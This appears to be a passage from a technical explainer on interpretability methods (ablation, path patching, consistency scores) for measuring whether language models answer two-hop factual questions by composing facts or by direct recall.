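Agreement of about 90% can be misleading when one set is much larger than the other. In Llama 2 7B, the ratio classifies about 288 of the 328 latent-reasoning questions as latent reasoning, but also about 182 of the 1,878 shortcut questions. Roughly 39% of the questions it classifies as latent reasoning were therefore labelled as shortcuts. The 90% figure also covers only the questions that the filters could label, and the unlabelled half presumably contains the harder cases.

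Yang, Sun and colleagues checked the ratio in two indirect ways. First, they replaced the subject, for example the Eiffel Tower with Big Ben. On latent-reasoning questions in the 7B model, the original bridge's attribute rate fell from 58% to 15%. This confirms that the rate depends on the entity in the question. But any measure of how much France-related vocabulary a hidden state contains would fall when the question is no longer about France, so the drop gives little evidence about whether the model uses that vocabulary.

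In the second check, the questions stayed the same, but the models were fine-tuned on text that put each question right next to its answer, to encourage a shortcut. In the 7B model, the bridge's rate on latent-reasoning questions fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's rate stayed almost level (38% to 37%). On these averages the ratio changes from positive to negative, as expected if the model switched routes. This is the better of the two checks, but it assumes that fine-tuning changed the route. A bridge swap before and after fine-tuning could have tested that assumption.

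A third result comes from questions with an added false statement of the first fact. An answer that the model recalls directly shouldn't depend on that fact. Depending on the model, the ratio was negative for 75–85% of questions where the model kept its correct answer and 41–54% of those where the false statement misled it. The difference is in the expected direction in all eight models. However, it is only a tendency across questions, and a model might also ignore a false statement because it is very sure of the true one.

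### The Lion King riddle

Sometimes a removal changes the model's answer, which looks like a more specific effect than a fall in the original answer's probability. One example comes from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Qwen3-32B answers a two-hop riddle about the Pride Lands with "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*. According to Yavuz, removing 18 "Lion King" neurons made the model answer "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. The "Lion King" neurons came from an attribution graph, but the published account omits how their number was chosen and what replaced their values.

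Yavuz tested how much of such a group is necessary. He used three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters and questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Here the bridge entity is Simba and the answer is Scar. He chose 12 neurons for each question and, at the last token, patched them rather than ablating them, using the values they take when the model answers the first hop alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

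| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge overtakes the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Generated text starts with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Same, with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Separate subsets each enough, where the full group works | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that put "Simba" ahead had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The last row of the table counts questions on which two subsets with no neuron in common could each overturn the model's original lead. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which that lead was below 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 with larger leads. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense because a small lead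 takes few neurons to overturn. A group may therefore look indispensable on one question and replaceable on another only because the leads differ, even if the model works the same way on both.

This evidence does little to distinguish composition from direct recall, because composition does not predict the answer "Simba". If a researcher replaced Simba with Harry Potter as the bridge entity, a model that composes its answer should say "Voldemort", who killed Harry's father. Yavuz's donor question has the same bridge entity as the original, so inserting the bridge alone should leave the answer as "Scar". The patched neurons more likely carry the donor's answer or a signal to stop after the first hop. Either could override "Scar", whether the model had composed it or recalled it. Cammarata's example is also hard to interpret as the removal of a bridge entity, since deleting Simba is unlikely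 to make the model say "Simba".

Part of the effect is also disruption. When Yavuz took the 12 values from an unrelated composed question, the margin still fell by 85–92% of its original size, about half as much as with the matching donor. He says he isn't claiming that the neurons encode only the bridge.

Neurons that represent the intermediate step would be a better target for ablation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Yavuz, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of these neurons in a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and changed the model's output by steering them.

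### What the fall can bound

Suppose again that Austin leads Sacramento by 7 points, 5 of them through Texas and 2 directly from Dallas, and that the contributions add up. If the ablation removes a fraction r of the compositional contribution C, later layers restore S points, and general damage costs D points, then

fall = rC − S + D.

| Invented case | r | S | D | Fall | Apparent compositional share |
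|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ablation | 100% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 71% |
| Incomplete, with self-repair | 80% | 1 | 0 | 3 | 43% |
| Complete, with general damage | 100% | 0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 93% |
| All three errors | 80% | 1 | 1 | 4 | 57% |

The fall is a lower bound on the compositional contribution if the ablation damages nothing beyond the bridge entity, as in the second case. It is an upper bound if the removal is complete and nothing compensates, as in the third. Most published ablations establish neither condition, so the fall can't be treated as either bound. If the routes are redundant, even a perfect ablation can produce almost no fall, so a lower bound near zero doesn't mean that the model never composes.

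Several controls help to establish one condition or the other:

- Apply the same ablation to the one-hop prompt "the capital of Texas is". If the model still answers "Austin", the removal is too weak or something is compensating, and survival on the Dallas question means little.
- Look for Texas again after the ablation, at later layers and other positions. If it has come back, the compositional route may still be working.
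- Ask something about Dallas that doesn't involve Texas, such as which river runs through it. If that answer suffers too, the ablation is doing general damage.
- Compare with the deletion of an equally prominent unrelated concept or, for neurons, resample them from questions of the same form. Yavuz's capital questions show why random neurons are not enough.
- Run the ablation on questions that the model probably answers directly, the comparison missing from the study by Yang, Sun and colleagues.
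- Report the original lead in logits, because it affects how easily an answer flips.

These controls can detect self-repair but don't prevent it. A researcher can prevent it by holding later components at their values from the ordinary run. But those values were computed with Texas present, so any held component that reads the bridge entity will still carry the influence of Texas to the answer. The researcher therefore has to decide which components to hold and which to recompute.

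## Path patching and where to draw the line between the two routes

In path patching, the researcher explicitly chooses what to hold fixed and what to recompute. Ordinary activation patching gives the new value to everything that reads from the altered component, while path patching changes only what one component passes to certain others. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study a small model, and *APP* (2025) still lists it among the most widely used ways of finding the components behind a behaviour.

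### The algorithm

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink. The model has to supply the recipient's name, "Mary". They studied the model's attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each attention layer. A head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and its values determine what it copies.

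The researcher chooses a sender, which is the head under study, and one or more receivers, which can be inputs to later heads or the final hidden state. The procedure then takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the recipient prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the recipient prompt again with the sender set to its donor value and all other heads frozen, meaning held at their values from step 2. Let the MLPs and the rescaling steps recompute. Save the values that now arrive at the receivers.
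4. Run the recipient prompt once more, changing only the receivers to the values saved in step 3. Let everything after them recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of step 2.

The other heads are frozen in step 3, so the sender's new value can reach a receiver only along the residual stream and through MLPs. If the receiver is the final hidden state, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the general version, in which the researcher picks sets of senders, receivers and frozen variables, and may leave the frozen set empty.

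The hidden state at "Dallas" might affect Austin's score through a component that represents Texas. Or it might affect the score directly, while the Texas component only strengthens or weakens that signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components can't distinguish these two cases, but that path patching, which is restricted to chosen connections, finds a direct connection only in the second.

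### What freezing does to compensation

Wang and colleagues found three heads with large positive direct effects on the correct name. Yet when they replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%, because other "backup" heads compensated. Ablation alone would have made the three heads look unimportant. Path patching reveals their contribution because it freezes the backup heads in step 3, which prevents them from compensating.

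The MLPs recompute even when heads are frozen, so they can still compensate, as they did in the experiments by McGrath and colleagues. A frozen head that reads the bridge entity still outputs information about Texas after the substitution, so any such head must be a receiver or stay unfrozen.

The researcher needs to know which heads carry the route before measuring it. Wang and colleagues worked backwards, first finding the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads. The same search could start from the logit for Austin. If the researcher uses the queries and keys of later heads as receivers, the search can also cover how Texas influences where attention goes, which attribution graphs omit.

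### Two sets of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to any set of paths between input and output. Their example is a network with two layers, f0 and f1, and residual connections around both:

G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Numbering the copies gives

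G(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0.

A researcher can now set some copies to Dallas and others to Oakland. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend using the same alternative input for every altered path. Otherwise, if three components computed the same thing and a later one averaged their outputs, feeding them Oakland, Chicago and Seattle would create a blend that no real question produces.

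The number of paths doubles with each added attention or MLP layer, so a transformer with 32 of each has 2⁶⁴ paths, even before counting separate heads and token positions. A researcher can divide these paths by location instead of listing them. The bridge site is the hidden state, or the part of one or more hidden states, that the researcher takes to hold the bridge entity. The compositional route is all the paths from the "Dallas" tokens to the output that pass through the bridge site, and the direct route is all the others.

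Let Y(a, b) be logit(Austin) − logit(Sacramento) when the direct paths start from city a and the compositional paths start from city b. With the Dallas run as the reference,

- compositional effect = Y(Dallas, Dallas) − Y(Dallas, Oakland)
- direct effect = Y(Dallas, Dallas) − Y(Oakland, Dallas)
- total effect = Y(Dallas, Dallas) − Y(Oakland, Oakland)

These are the natural effects defined earlier, with a specific location in place of "the bridge". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their calculation exactly matches Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect.

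Measuring all three takes four runs. Each city needs an ordinary run and a mixed run, in which the site is set to its value from the other city's ordinary run. Trying the site at each of 32 layers takes 66 runs, since the two ordinary runs can be reused for every layer. If we restrict the site's influence to certain receivers, each mixed value requires both step 3 and step 4, so a single site takes six runs.

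When the site is a whole hidden state and everything after it recomputes, the mixed run is the same as the whole-state swap described earlier, so path patching gives the same number. With path patching, we can also specify which paths the measurement covers and restrict it to fewer of them.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a set of paths by the proportion of the total effect it explains. They keep those paths on the original input, switch all the others, and compare the change in output with the total effect. In the four-cell example from earlier, when only the direct paths receive the Oakland input, Austin's lead falls by 4 of 12 points, so the compositional paths explain the other 8, or 67%. When only the compositional paths receive it, the lead falls by 7, so the direct paths explain the other 5, or 42%.

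These figures add up to 109% after rounding. Such sums can go much higher, because the score measures whether a set of paths is sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components whose output is set by majority vote. With five components, any three explain 100% of the effect. So even if the compositional route explains 100% of the effect, the direct route might too.

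A simple diagram of a route, such as "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin", may also leave out many of the paths that matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of how a two-layer model continues a repeated sequence, and found that the paths in that account explained only 28% of the effect. Adding more paths raised this to 73.5%.

### The choice of bridge site

If the site is the whole hidden state at "Dallas", it still holds information about Dallas itself, and any use later layers make of that information counts as compositional. If the site is only the output of the components that write Texas, the residual connection carries the information about Dallas past those components. A later layer could use it to look up Texas again, and that lookup would count as direct.

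Suppose the total effect is 12 points and contributions add. At the site's layer, the model has two copies of Texas, one at the "Dallas" position and one at the final token. Paths through the first copy contribute 4 points and paths through the second contribute 3. Information about Dallas itself contributes 2 points from the "Dallas" position and 3 from the final token, which received it in an earlier layer. The true compositional share is therefore (4 + 3)/12, or 58%.

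| Bridge site | Points through the site | Apparent compositional share |
|---|---|---|
| Texas at the final token | 3 | 25% |
| Texas at "Dallas" | 4 | 33% |
| Whole hidden state at "Dallas" | 6 | 50% |
| Texas at both positions | 7 | 58% |
| Whole hidden states at both positions | 12 | 100% |

The last figure would be 100% for any model in which only those two positions hold information about the city, because every path would then pass through the site. Widening the site can only move paths from the direct set to the compositional one. This usually raises the compositional share, but can lower it if the added paths work against the answer. Wang and colleagues found two heads that consistently worked against the answer in their task.

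In a real model, the copies' effects may not be additive. Replacing only one copy leaves both Texas and California in the model's activations. This conflict does not arise in an ordinary run, and later layers could resolve it in favour of either state.

Researchers have usually chosen where to patch by decoding the model's hidden states. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained an eight-layer model on invented facts and chose layer 5 at the position of the first relation. The logit lens showed the bridge entity clearly there, and after that layer the answer began to rise at the next position. As a control, the experimenters replaced the second relation's state with one from a question with a different answer, so that the model couldn't succeed by using an answer already stored there. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* replaced only the directions that a trained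 probe associates with the entity. Doing this at one position gave the answer implied by the donor in 79–97% of cases, depending on how many times the layers had already run.

Those models took short sequences in a fixed format as input, so there were few sites to test. An English question has more tokens and a pretrained model has more layers, so a site that works well may be one of several. Reporting the share for a series of sites, each containing the previous one, is therefore safer than reporting it for a single site. If adding a second position raises the share from 33% to 58%, the first site was too narrow.

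### The recanting witness

Even with a well-chosen site, the two routes share their early steps. For instance, the hidden state at "Dallas" after layer 3 feeds both the bridge site and paths that avoid it. To measure the compositional effect, that hidden state must take its Oakland value along the paths to the site and its Dallas value along the rest. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, 2005) call such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story.

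Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches, which patients treat with antibiotics and painkillers. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotic use, so we would have to use its value with AZT on the direct path and its value without AZT on the path through antibiotics.

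Researchers can't observe a patient's pneumonia both with and without the drug, so observational data and experiments are not enough to estimate the effect. Avin and colleagues constructed two models that predict the same result for every possible experiment but imply different path-specific effects. They proved that such effects generally can't be estimated when there is a recanting witness, although they can be in special cases such as linear models. In their example, the corresponding effect for painkillers can be estimated because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

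In a transformer, a researcher can compute the layer-3 state once for Dallas and once for Oakland, then send each version along its own paths. This is equivalent to numbering the copies of x in the formula above. The researcher can then compute the effect that no medical trial could estimate, using four runs of the model.

It is less clear whether the result applies to the network's ordinary behaviour. In the mixed run, the final token may receive Dallas from one place and California from another. A post from the AI research company Conjecture calls the resulting states "chimera" activations, because they occur in neither of the original runs. The output is the network's real response to that mixture, but the network may never have processed anything like it in training.

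The same post notes that one component may have different interpretations along different paths. The layer-3 state might already contain a trace of Texas. A path that branches off from that state and bypasses the site would then carry the bridge entity to the answer, but the definition would count it as direct. Moving the site to an earlier layer would make that path count as compositional, but it would also bring in more information about Dallas itself. A boundary based only on location in the network can't separate information about Texas from information about Dallas if both follow the same path.

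### A larger effect in wrong answers

A question's word order can make the boundary between the two routes easier to draw. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge is Maria and the answer is Leopold. The hidden state at "mother" can't contain anything about "spouse", which comes later. In the Dallas prompt, "capital" comes before the position where the bridge forms, so the hidden state there can already contain information about it.

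On 568 questions about chains of people, Llama 2 7B gave the right answer 52.3% of the time and the bridge entity 42.4% of the time. In the other 5.3%, it applied the second relation to the first person, which here would give Mozart's own wife. Yu and colleagues then used activation patching to measure how important the position of the first relation ("mother") was when the model answered correctly and when it answered with the bridge:

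| Model | Correct answers | Answers that stopped at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.66% | 5.43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.98% | 18.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.23% | 21.52% |

The position that should hold the bridge mattered two to four times as much when the model failed to compose. A second method, which they call logit flow, showed the same pattern. It scores a neuron in a deep layer by how much its output v raises the log-probability of the predicted answer when added to the layer's input h:

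importance = log p(answer | h + v) − log p(answer | h)

Logit flow then scores neurons in earlier layers by how strongly they activate the important attention neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first relation's position scored 6.38% for correct answers and 32.18% for wrong ones. The patching results are better causal evidence because logit flow analyses activations without changing them.

Yu and colleagues attribute the pattern to timing. The state at "mother" is the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or with "'s spouse is", and in its upper layers it promotes "Maria" as the next word. In the failures, information from that state reaches the final token around layer 28 of 32. The few remaining layers raise the score for Leopold, but they raise the score for Maria more.

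A large effect through the bridge site is not enough to show composition, because the paths through it can also lead the model to output the bridge entity itself as the answer. Measuring the logit difference between the correct and counterfactual answers helps because it leaves out the bridge entity's logit, whereas measuring the probability of whatever the model outputs would count the bridge entity as an answer.

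The 1.66% for correct answers also doesn't mean that nearly all of them came by the direct route, especially since Yu and colleagues had removed questions with known shortcuts. They suggest that the final token mostly takes its information from the position of the name, "Mozart". The model could compute Maria from that information at the final token, in which case a site at "mother" would miss the compositional route.

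One test of the timing explanation adds a small trained module, back attention, that lets an early layer read from later ones. With the module, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 8.8% to 42.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the Mozart example, the module learned to bring the state at "mother" from layers 27–30 back to layer 6 at the final token, as the explanation predicts. Some of the gain may come from training on this kind of question.

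### No fixed order of layers

Choosing a site by layer assumes that the bridge appears before the answer. The earlier statement that two-hop questions show no inversion of this order is true only of averages. *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026) found that in Llama 3 8B, the bridge first became readable at the subject around layer 5 on average, and the answer at the final token around layer 10. But among individual questions on which both entities were readable, the answer appeared before the bridge on 37.2% of 258 two-hop questions and 69.8% of 116 four-hop questions.

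Some of these cases may be noise. Text decoded from early layers can name a common entity, such as a country, by chance, and one such reading is enough to make an answer seem to appear early. But filtering out the least relevant readings did not remove the average inversion on four-hop questions, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

If Austin is readable at the final token in layer 4 and Texas becomes readable at "Dallas" only in layer 7, a site at layer 7 can't have produced the trace of Austin. Either the bridge was present earlier in a form the method couldn't read, or the trace came by the direct route. To test whether the model uses the trace, the researchers added noise to the subject's input vector, saved the resulting activations, and inserted them one at a time into a clean run. In the older GPT-J, disturbing the final tokens in early layers lowered the probability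 of the correct answer more than disturbing the subject did. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the final tokens in early layers had much less effect than disturbing the subject.

The paper's account of these results treats the answer's probability as a weighted sum over routes:

P(answer) ≈ P(hop by hop) · P(answer | hop by hop) + P(direct) · P(answer | direct) + other routes

A transformer computes all its paths in the same run instead of choosing one route per question, so the weights aren't the shares of composed and directly recalled answers, although they look like them. The interventions measure the effects of single activations, and the weights can't be calculated from those effects.

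In path patching, one site layer won't suit every question. A researcher can set the layer separately for each question or use a site that spans several layers. Setting the layer by decoding the bridge entity will favour questions on which the bridge is easy to decode, and a multi-layer site may include more of the direct route.

### Intervening on the direct route

All the splits so far define the direct route as whatever avoids the bridge site. Some researchers have instead looked for components that carry the direct route. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) began with 3,000 questions of two to four hops. For more than two-thirds of them, the first and last entities appeared together somewhere in Wikipedia. In a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, those entities are "Twitter"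 and "United States of America", which appeared together 35,435 times.

They then looked for the MLP neurons that mattered most to each answer. Their method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value w in m = 20 steps and adds up how sensitive the answer's probability P is along the way:

score = (w/m) · Σ ∂P(k·w/m)/∂w, for k = 1 to m

They reasoned that a model that composes its answer should use many of the same neurons for the multi-hop question as for the separate single-hop questions. In GPT-J the overlap was 2.9% when the two entities appeared together more than ten times and 3.4% otherwise. Prompting the model to write out its steps raised the figures to 3.5% and 3.6%.

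The differences are in the direction that shortcuts would produce, but they are small. The overlap is also low everywhere, partly because the single-hop questions together activate about ten times as many neurons, so it can't be used to estimate either route's share. A model might well compose an answer using different neurons from those it uses for the single-hop questions, since other experiments have found that models can represent an inferred entity differently from a named one and may look up the second fact in later layers.

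Ju and colleagues then edited single facts in the models and attributed about 20% of the resulting multi-hop failures to shortcuts. They erased the neurons they associated with shortcuts for entities that often appear together, which significantly reduced these failures and made editing more successful overall. We would expect this if the neurons carried a direct link to the old answer. But the score picks out neurons that raise the answer's probability by any route, including a compositional one that still uses the old bridge entity. Repeating the bridge swap before and after the erasure would help distinguish the direct route from the compositional one. If the neurons contribute only to the direct route, erasing them should reduce the direct effect and leave the effect of the swap, in logits, about the same.

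A researcher who finds components of the direct route can measure both routes and leave the rest unassigned. In the example with two copies of Texas, suppose the researcher knows only about the copy at "Dallas", which contributes 4 points. Treating the remainder as direct gives that route 8 of 12 points, or 67%, when the true figure is 5 points, or 42%. The reverse swap doesn't correct this, because the overlooked copy is among the paths that avoid the site. If the researcher also identifies the heads that carry Dallas to the final token early on, and these contribute 3 points, the result is 33% compositional, 25% direct and 42% unassigned. The overlooked copy is then part of the unassigned share instead of being counted as direct recall.

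The researcher can then test the unassigned paths by replacing Dallas with another Texan city. Paths that carry Dallas itself should change, while paths that carry only Texas should hardly change. Houston may be a poor choice if the model links it to Austin as strongly as it links Dallas to Austin, so a Texan town that rarely appears alongside Austin in text would be a better replacement.

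## Consistency scores

The methods described so far replace or remove the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues instead strengthened the model's recall of it by a tiny amount and checked whether the model's answer to the two-hop question moved closer to its answer to the matching one-hop question. For example, if slightly stronger recall of Texas makes the completion of "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" more like the completion of "the capital of Texas is", the model is probably using Texas. The method needs two scores, one for how strongly the model recalls the bridge entity and one for how closely the two completions agree.

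### The entity recall score

The first score applies the logit lens to the hidden state at the last token of the description, which here is "Dallas":

recall(h) = log p(first token of e2 | h),

where p is the distribution over tokens that the lens reads from the hidden state h at a given layer. If the lens gives "Texas" a probability of 1%, the score is −4.6, and at 10% it is −2.3. Because only the first token counts, the score is vague for some names. One bridge entity in the dataset is the University of Mumbai, and "University" fits many others.

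To test the first hop, Yang and colleagues changed the description so that it no longer referred to the bridge entity. In "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder, they replaced either "Superstition" with another song, such as "Thriller", or "the singer of" with "a plagiarist of". The prompt counts as a success if recall of Stevie Wonder is higher with the original description. If the description made no difference, about half the prompts would succeed by chance.

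A model can pass the version with a new entity just by associating Dallas with Texas. The version with a new relation is harder to pass that way, because the entity stays in the prompt. Some of the new relations only negate the original, as in "the country which does not have Warsaw as its capital", and these prompts could still raise the score for Poland.

### The consistency score

Let p1 be the model's distribution over next tokens after the one-hop prompt and p2 its distribution after the two-hop prompt. Then

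consistency = ½ Σ p1(t) log p2(t) + ½ Σ p2(t) log p1(t),

summed over every token t in the vocabulary. Each sum is a cross-entropy with its sign reversed. Cross-entropy measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another, and averaging the two directions makes the score symmetric. It is never above 0, and higher values are meant to indicate closer agreement.

Yang and colleagues preferred consistency scores to accuracy for several reasons. If a model gets the one-hop question wrong, a composed answer to the two-hop question will be wrong too, so accuracy would not detect the composition. Accuracy also depends on which answers the dataset accepts, and it is unaffected by shifts too small to change the top answer.

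They chose cross-entropy over the KL divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions, because the KL divergence contains an entropy term (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) that they thought could outweigh the rest. The KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, but the consistency score can keep rising past that point if the two-hop distribution becomes more certain. For example, if the one-hop completion gives Austin 60% and Houston 40%, the score is highest when the two-hop completion gives Austin about 69%.

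As a check, Yang and colleagues computed the score for prompts that supplied some of the facts. The score was lowest for plain two-hop prompts. It was higher when the prompt only identified the singer as Stevie Wonder than when it also named his mother, which let the model copy the name. This reasonably supports treating the level of the score as a sign that the model is using its own knowledge of Stevie Wonder, but the main experiment uses only whether the score rises or falls.

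### The gradient test

Recall and consistency both depend on the hidden state h at "Dallas". The test moves h in the direction that increases recall fastest, which is the gradient of the recall score:

h(α) = h + α · ∇recall(h)

It then takes the derivative of consistency with respect to α at α = 0. By the chain rule, this is

d consistency / dα = ∇consistency(h) · ∇recall(h),

which is positive when the two gradients are less than 90° apart. A positive sign counts as a success for the second hop. The researchers repeated this at each layer, and reported the fraction of prompts with a positive sign. In a randomly initialised model the fraction was about 0.5, which they took as the chance level.

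### Results on LLaMA-2

The experiments, from early 2024, used three sizes of LLaMA-2, a model family from 2023. The dataset, TwoHopFact, has 45,595 two-hop prompts, each with a matching one-hop prompt, and covers 52 types of composition, such as the mother of a song's singer. The table gives the highest success rate at any layer.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity replaced | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
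| First hop, relation replaced | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

In the 7B model, both hops succeeded on at most 46% of prompts when the entity was replaced and at most 38% when the relation was replaced, compared with a chance level of 25%. These percentages do not measure the size of the effect.

The first hop improved with model size, but the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggested that this might be why an earlier study had found that the compositionality gap did not shrink in larger models. Khandelwal and Pavlick later tested Llama 3 models and found a much smaller gap in the largest model than in the smallest.

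Results varied a lot between types of composition. When the question asked for the president of a country identified by its anthem, the second-hop frequency was 0.84, 0.89 and 0.82 at the three model sizes. The paper's introduction describes strong evidence of multi-hop reasoning in up to 23% of types, "occurring in more than 80% of the cases". The 23% is 12 of the 52 types in the 70B model. The threshold for both hops together was 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), so the 80% describes each hop separately, and both hops may have succeeded on as few as 64% of a type's prompts.

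The second-hop peak is also at a layer where an ordinary second hop seems unlikely, which is awkward for the method. In the 7B model, the peak of 0.64 was at layer 30, the second-to-last layer. A change at "Dallas" after layer 30 can reach the final token only through the last layer's attention, which leaves a single MLP to look up the capital. Biran and colleagues found that information in the same model moves to the final token mostly in the middle layers. By layer 30, the state at "Dallas" may already hold candidate answers, since the prompt mentions the capital first. The frequency was also significantly above 0.5 in the middle layers, which fits composition better, but it was lower there.

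### Correcting for chance

A frequency of 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of prompts use the bridge entity, because many would succeed by chance. Suppose a fraction q of prompts always respond positively and the rest behave like coin flips. Then

f = q + (1 − q)/2, so q = 2f − 1.

For f = 0.64, q is 0.28. On this assumption, the second-hop results imply that 28% of prompts respond reliably in the 7B model, 30% in the 13B model and 22% in the 70B model.

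This assumption affects the estimate of q. If a fraction n of prompts always respond negatively, the same calculation gives q − n = 0.28. q could then be anywhere from 0.28, if no prompt always responds negatively, to 0.64, if no prompt is a coin flip and n is 0.36. The overall frequency can't distinguish these cases, but rerunning the test on several paraphrases of each question would help, because reliable responses should keep the same sign while coin flips should vary.

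The figure for both hops needs a similar correction. If q1 and q2 are the fractions that respond reliably on each hop, q12 is the fraction that do so on both, and the coin flips are independent, then

frequency of both = ¼ (1 + q1 + q2 + q12).

With the entity replaced, the 7B model's peaks give q1 = 0.42 and q2 = 0.28, and the joint frequency of 0.46 then gives q12 = 0.14. The three peaks may come from different layers, though. If q1 or q2 was lower at the layer where the joint frequency peaked, q12 would be higher, up to 0.28. So although both hops succeed on 46% of prompts, they would do so reliably on only about 14–28% of all prompts.

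The joint frequency of 0.46 is close to the product of the separate frequencies, 0.71 × 0.64 = 0.45, which is what we'd expect if success on one hop were independent of success on the other. The joint result may therefore add little to the two separate ones, although a proper comparison would need all three frequencies from the same layer.

### Direction without size

Even a perfectly measured q would not measure how much the bridge contributes. Suppose that Texas accounts for 7 of the 12 points between the Dallas and Oakland questions in one model, and for only 0.1 in another. If strengthening Texas slightly moves the two-hop answer towards the one-hop answer on every question, both models get a frequency of 1 and a q of 1. q can also understate the bridge's contribution. A model that relies entirely on Texas may already represent it so strongly that strengthening it further has no useful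 effect, and the sign of the change then depends on side effects.

The published frequencies leave out the derivative's magnitude. Dividing the derivative by the squared length of the recall gradient would give the change in consistency per unit of recall, which is easier to compare between prompts. But this is still a slope at one point, so it may not predict what happens when California replaces Texas.

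*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) describes a related experiment that alters the information about the bridge entity in the hidden state at the last token and records the size of the change in the answer's probability. This is closer to an indirect effect, but expressing it as a share of the total effect would require measuring the total effect on the same scale.

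### Three hard cases

A strong direct route may already make the two completions agree. If p2 equals p1 exactly, they can't become more alike, yet the derivative is usually not zero. It reduces to

½ Σ log p1(t) · dp2(t)/dα,

which is positive whenever the step moves probability towards tokens that were already likely. The test then counts a success if a stronger Texas makes the model more certain and a failure if it makes the model less certain, and neither result shows how it reached Austin. TwoHopFact contains questions with very easy shortcuts. One asks for the country where the president of Somalia was born, and the answer is Somalia. Another asks who founded the organisation led by Vasily Levanov, and the answer is Vasily Levanov. Shortcut-free question sets would avoid such cases.

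The second case is a wrong one-hop answer. The score handles this well if the model assigns the wrong answer high probability. Suppose a model completes "the capital of Texas is" with "Houston", but also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Strengthening Texas should move the two-hop answer towards Houston. Accuracy then falls, but consistency rises, which correctly indicates that the model uses the bridge.

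A consistency score works less well when the model doesn't know the answer. If asked to name an obscure singer's mother, a model may spread its probability over common women's names after either prompt. Changes in agreement then reflect the model's guessing habits more than any fact about the singer. Such cases may be common. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on TwoHopFact, and Qwen2.5 answered only 39% of the one-hop prompts correctly at 7B and 40% at 14B. LLaMA-2's accuracy may differ, but the dataset is hard for models of this size.

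In the third case, the step mainly makes the model more likely to output the bridge entity's name. This can happen because the recall score is the log-probability of that name. Yang and colleagues showed that in most middle and late layers, the same step usually made LLaMA-2 7B more likely to write "Stevie" after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition',". They presented this as evidence that the score measures recall, which is fair, but it also shows that the step pushes the model toward naming the bridge entity.

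A small invented example shows how this can hide composition:

| Next token | One-hop prompt | Two-hop prompt | Two-hop prompt after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 90% | 50% | 51% |
| Texas | 0.1% | 10% | 11% |
| Houston | 9.9% | 40% | 38% |

The step makes the correct answer more likely, as it should if the model composes. But the one-hop prompt almost never produces "Texas", so the score heavily penalises the extra point for "Texas". Consistency therefore falls from −1.193 to −1.198, which the test counts as a failure.

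Consistency scores can also err in the other direction, by improving without any second hop. The one-hop prompt contains the word "Texas", and models sometimes repeat words from the prompt. If the one-hop completion gave "Texas" a probability of 2% and the two-hop completion gave it 0.2%, raising only that word's probability in the two-hop completion would improve consistency.

Answering with the bridge entity is a common error in edited models too. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* found that it made up 25–56% of models' errors on a set of two-hop questions after two kinds of editing, one of them fine-tuning.

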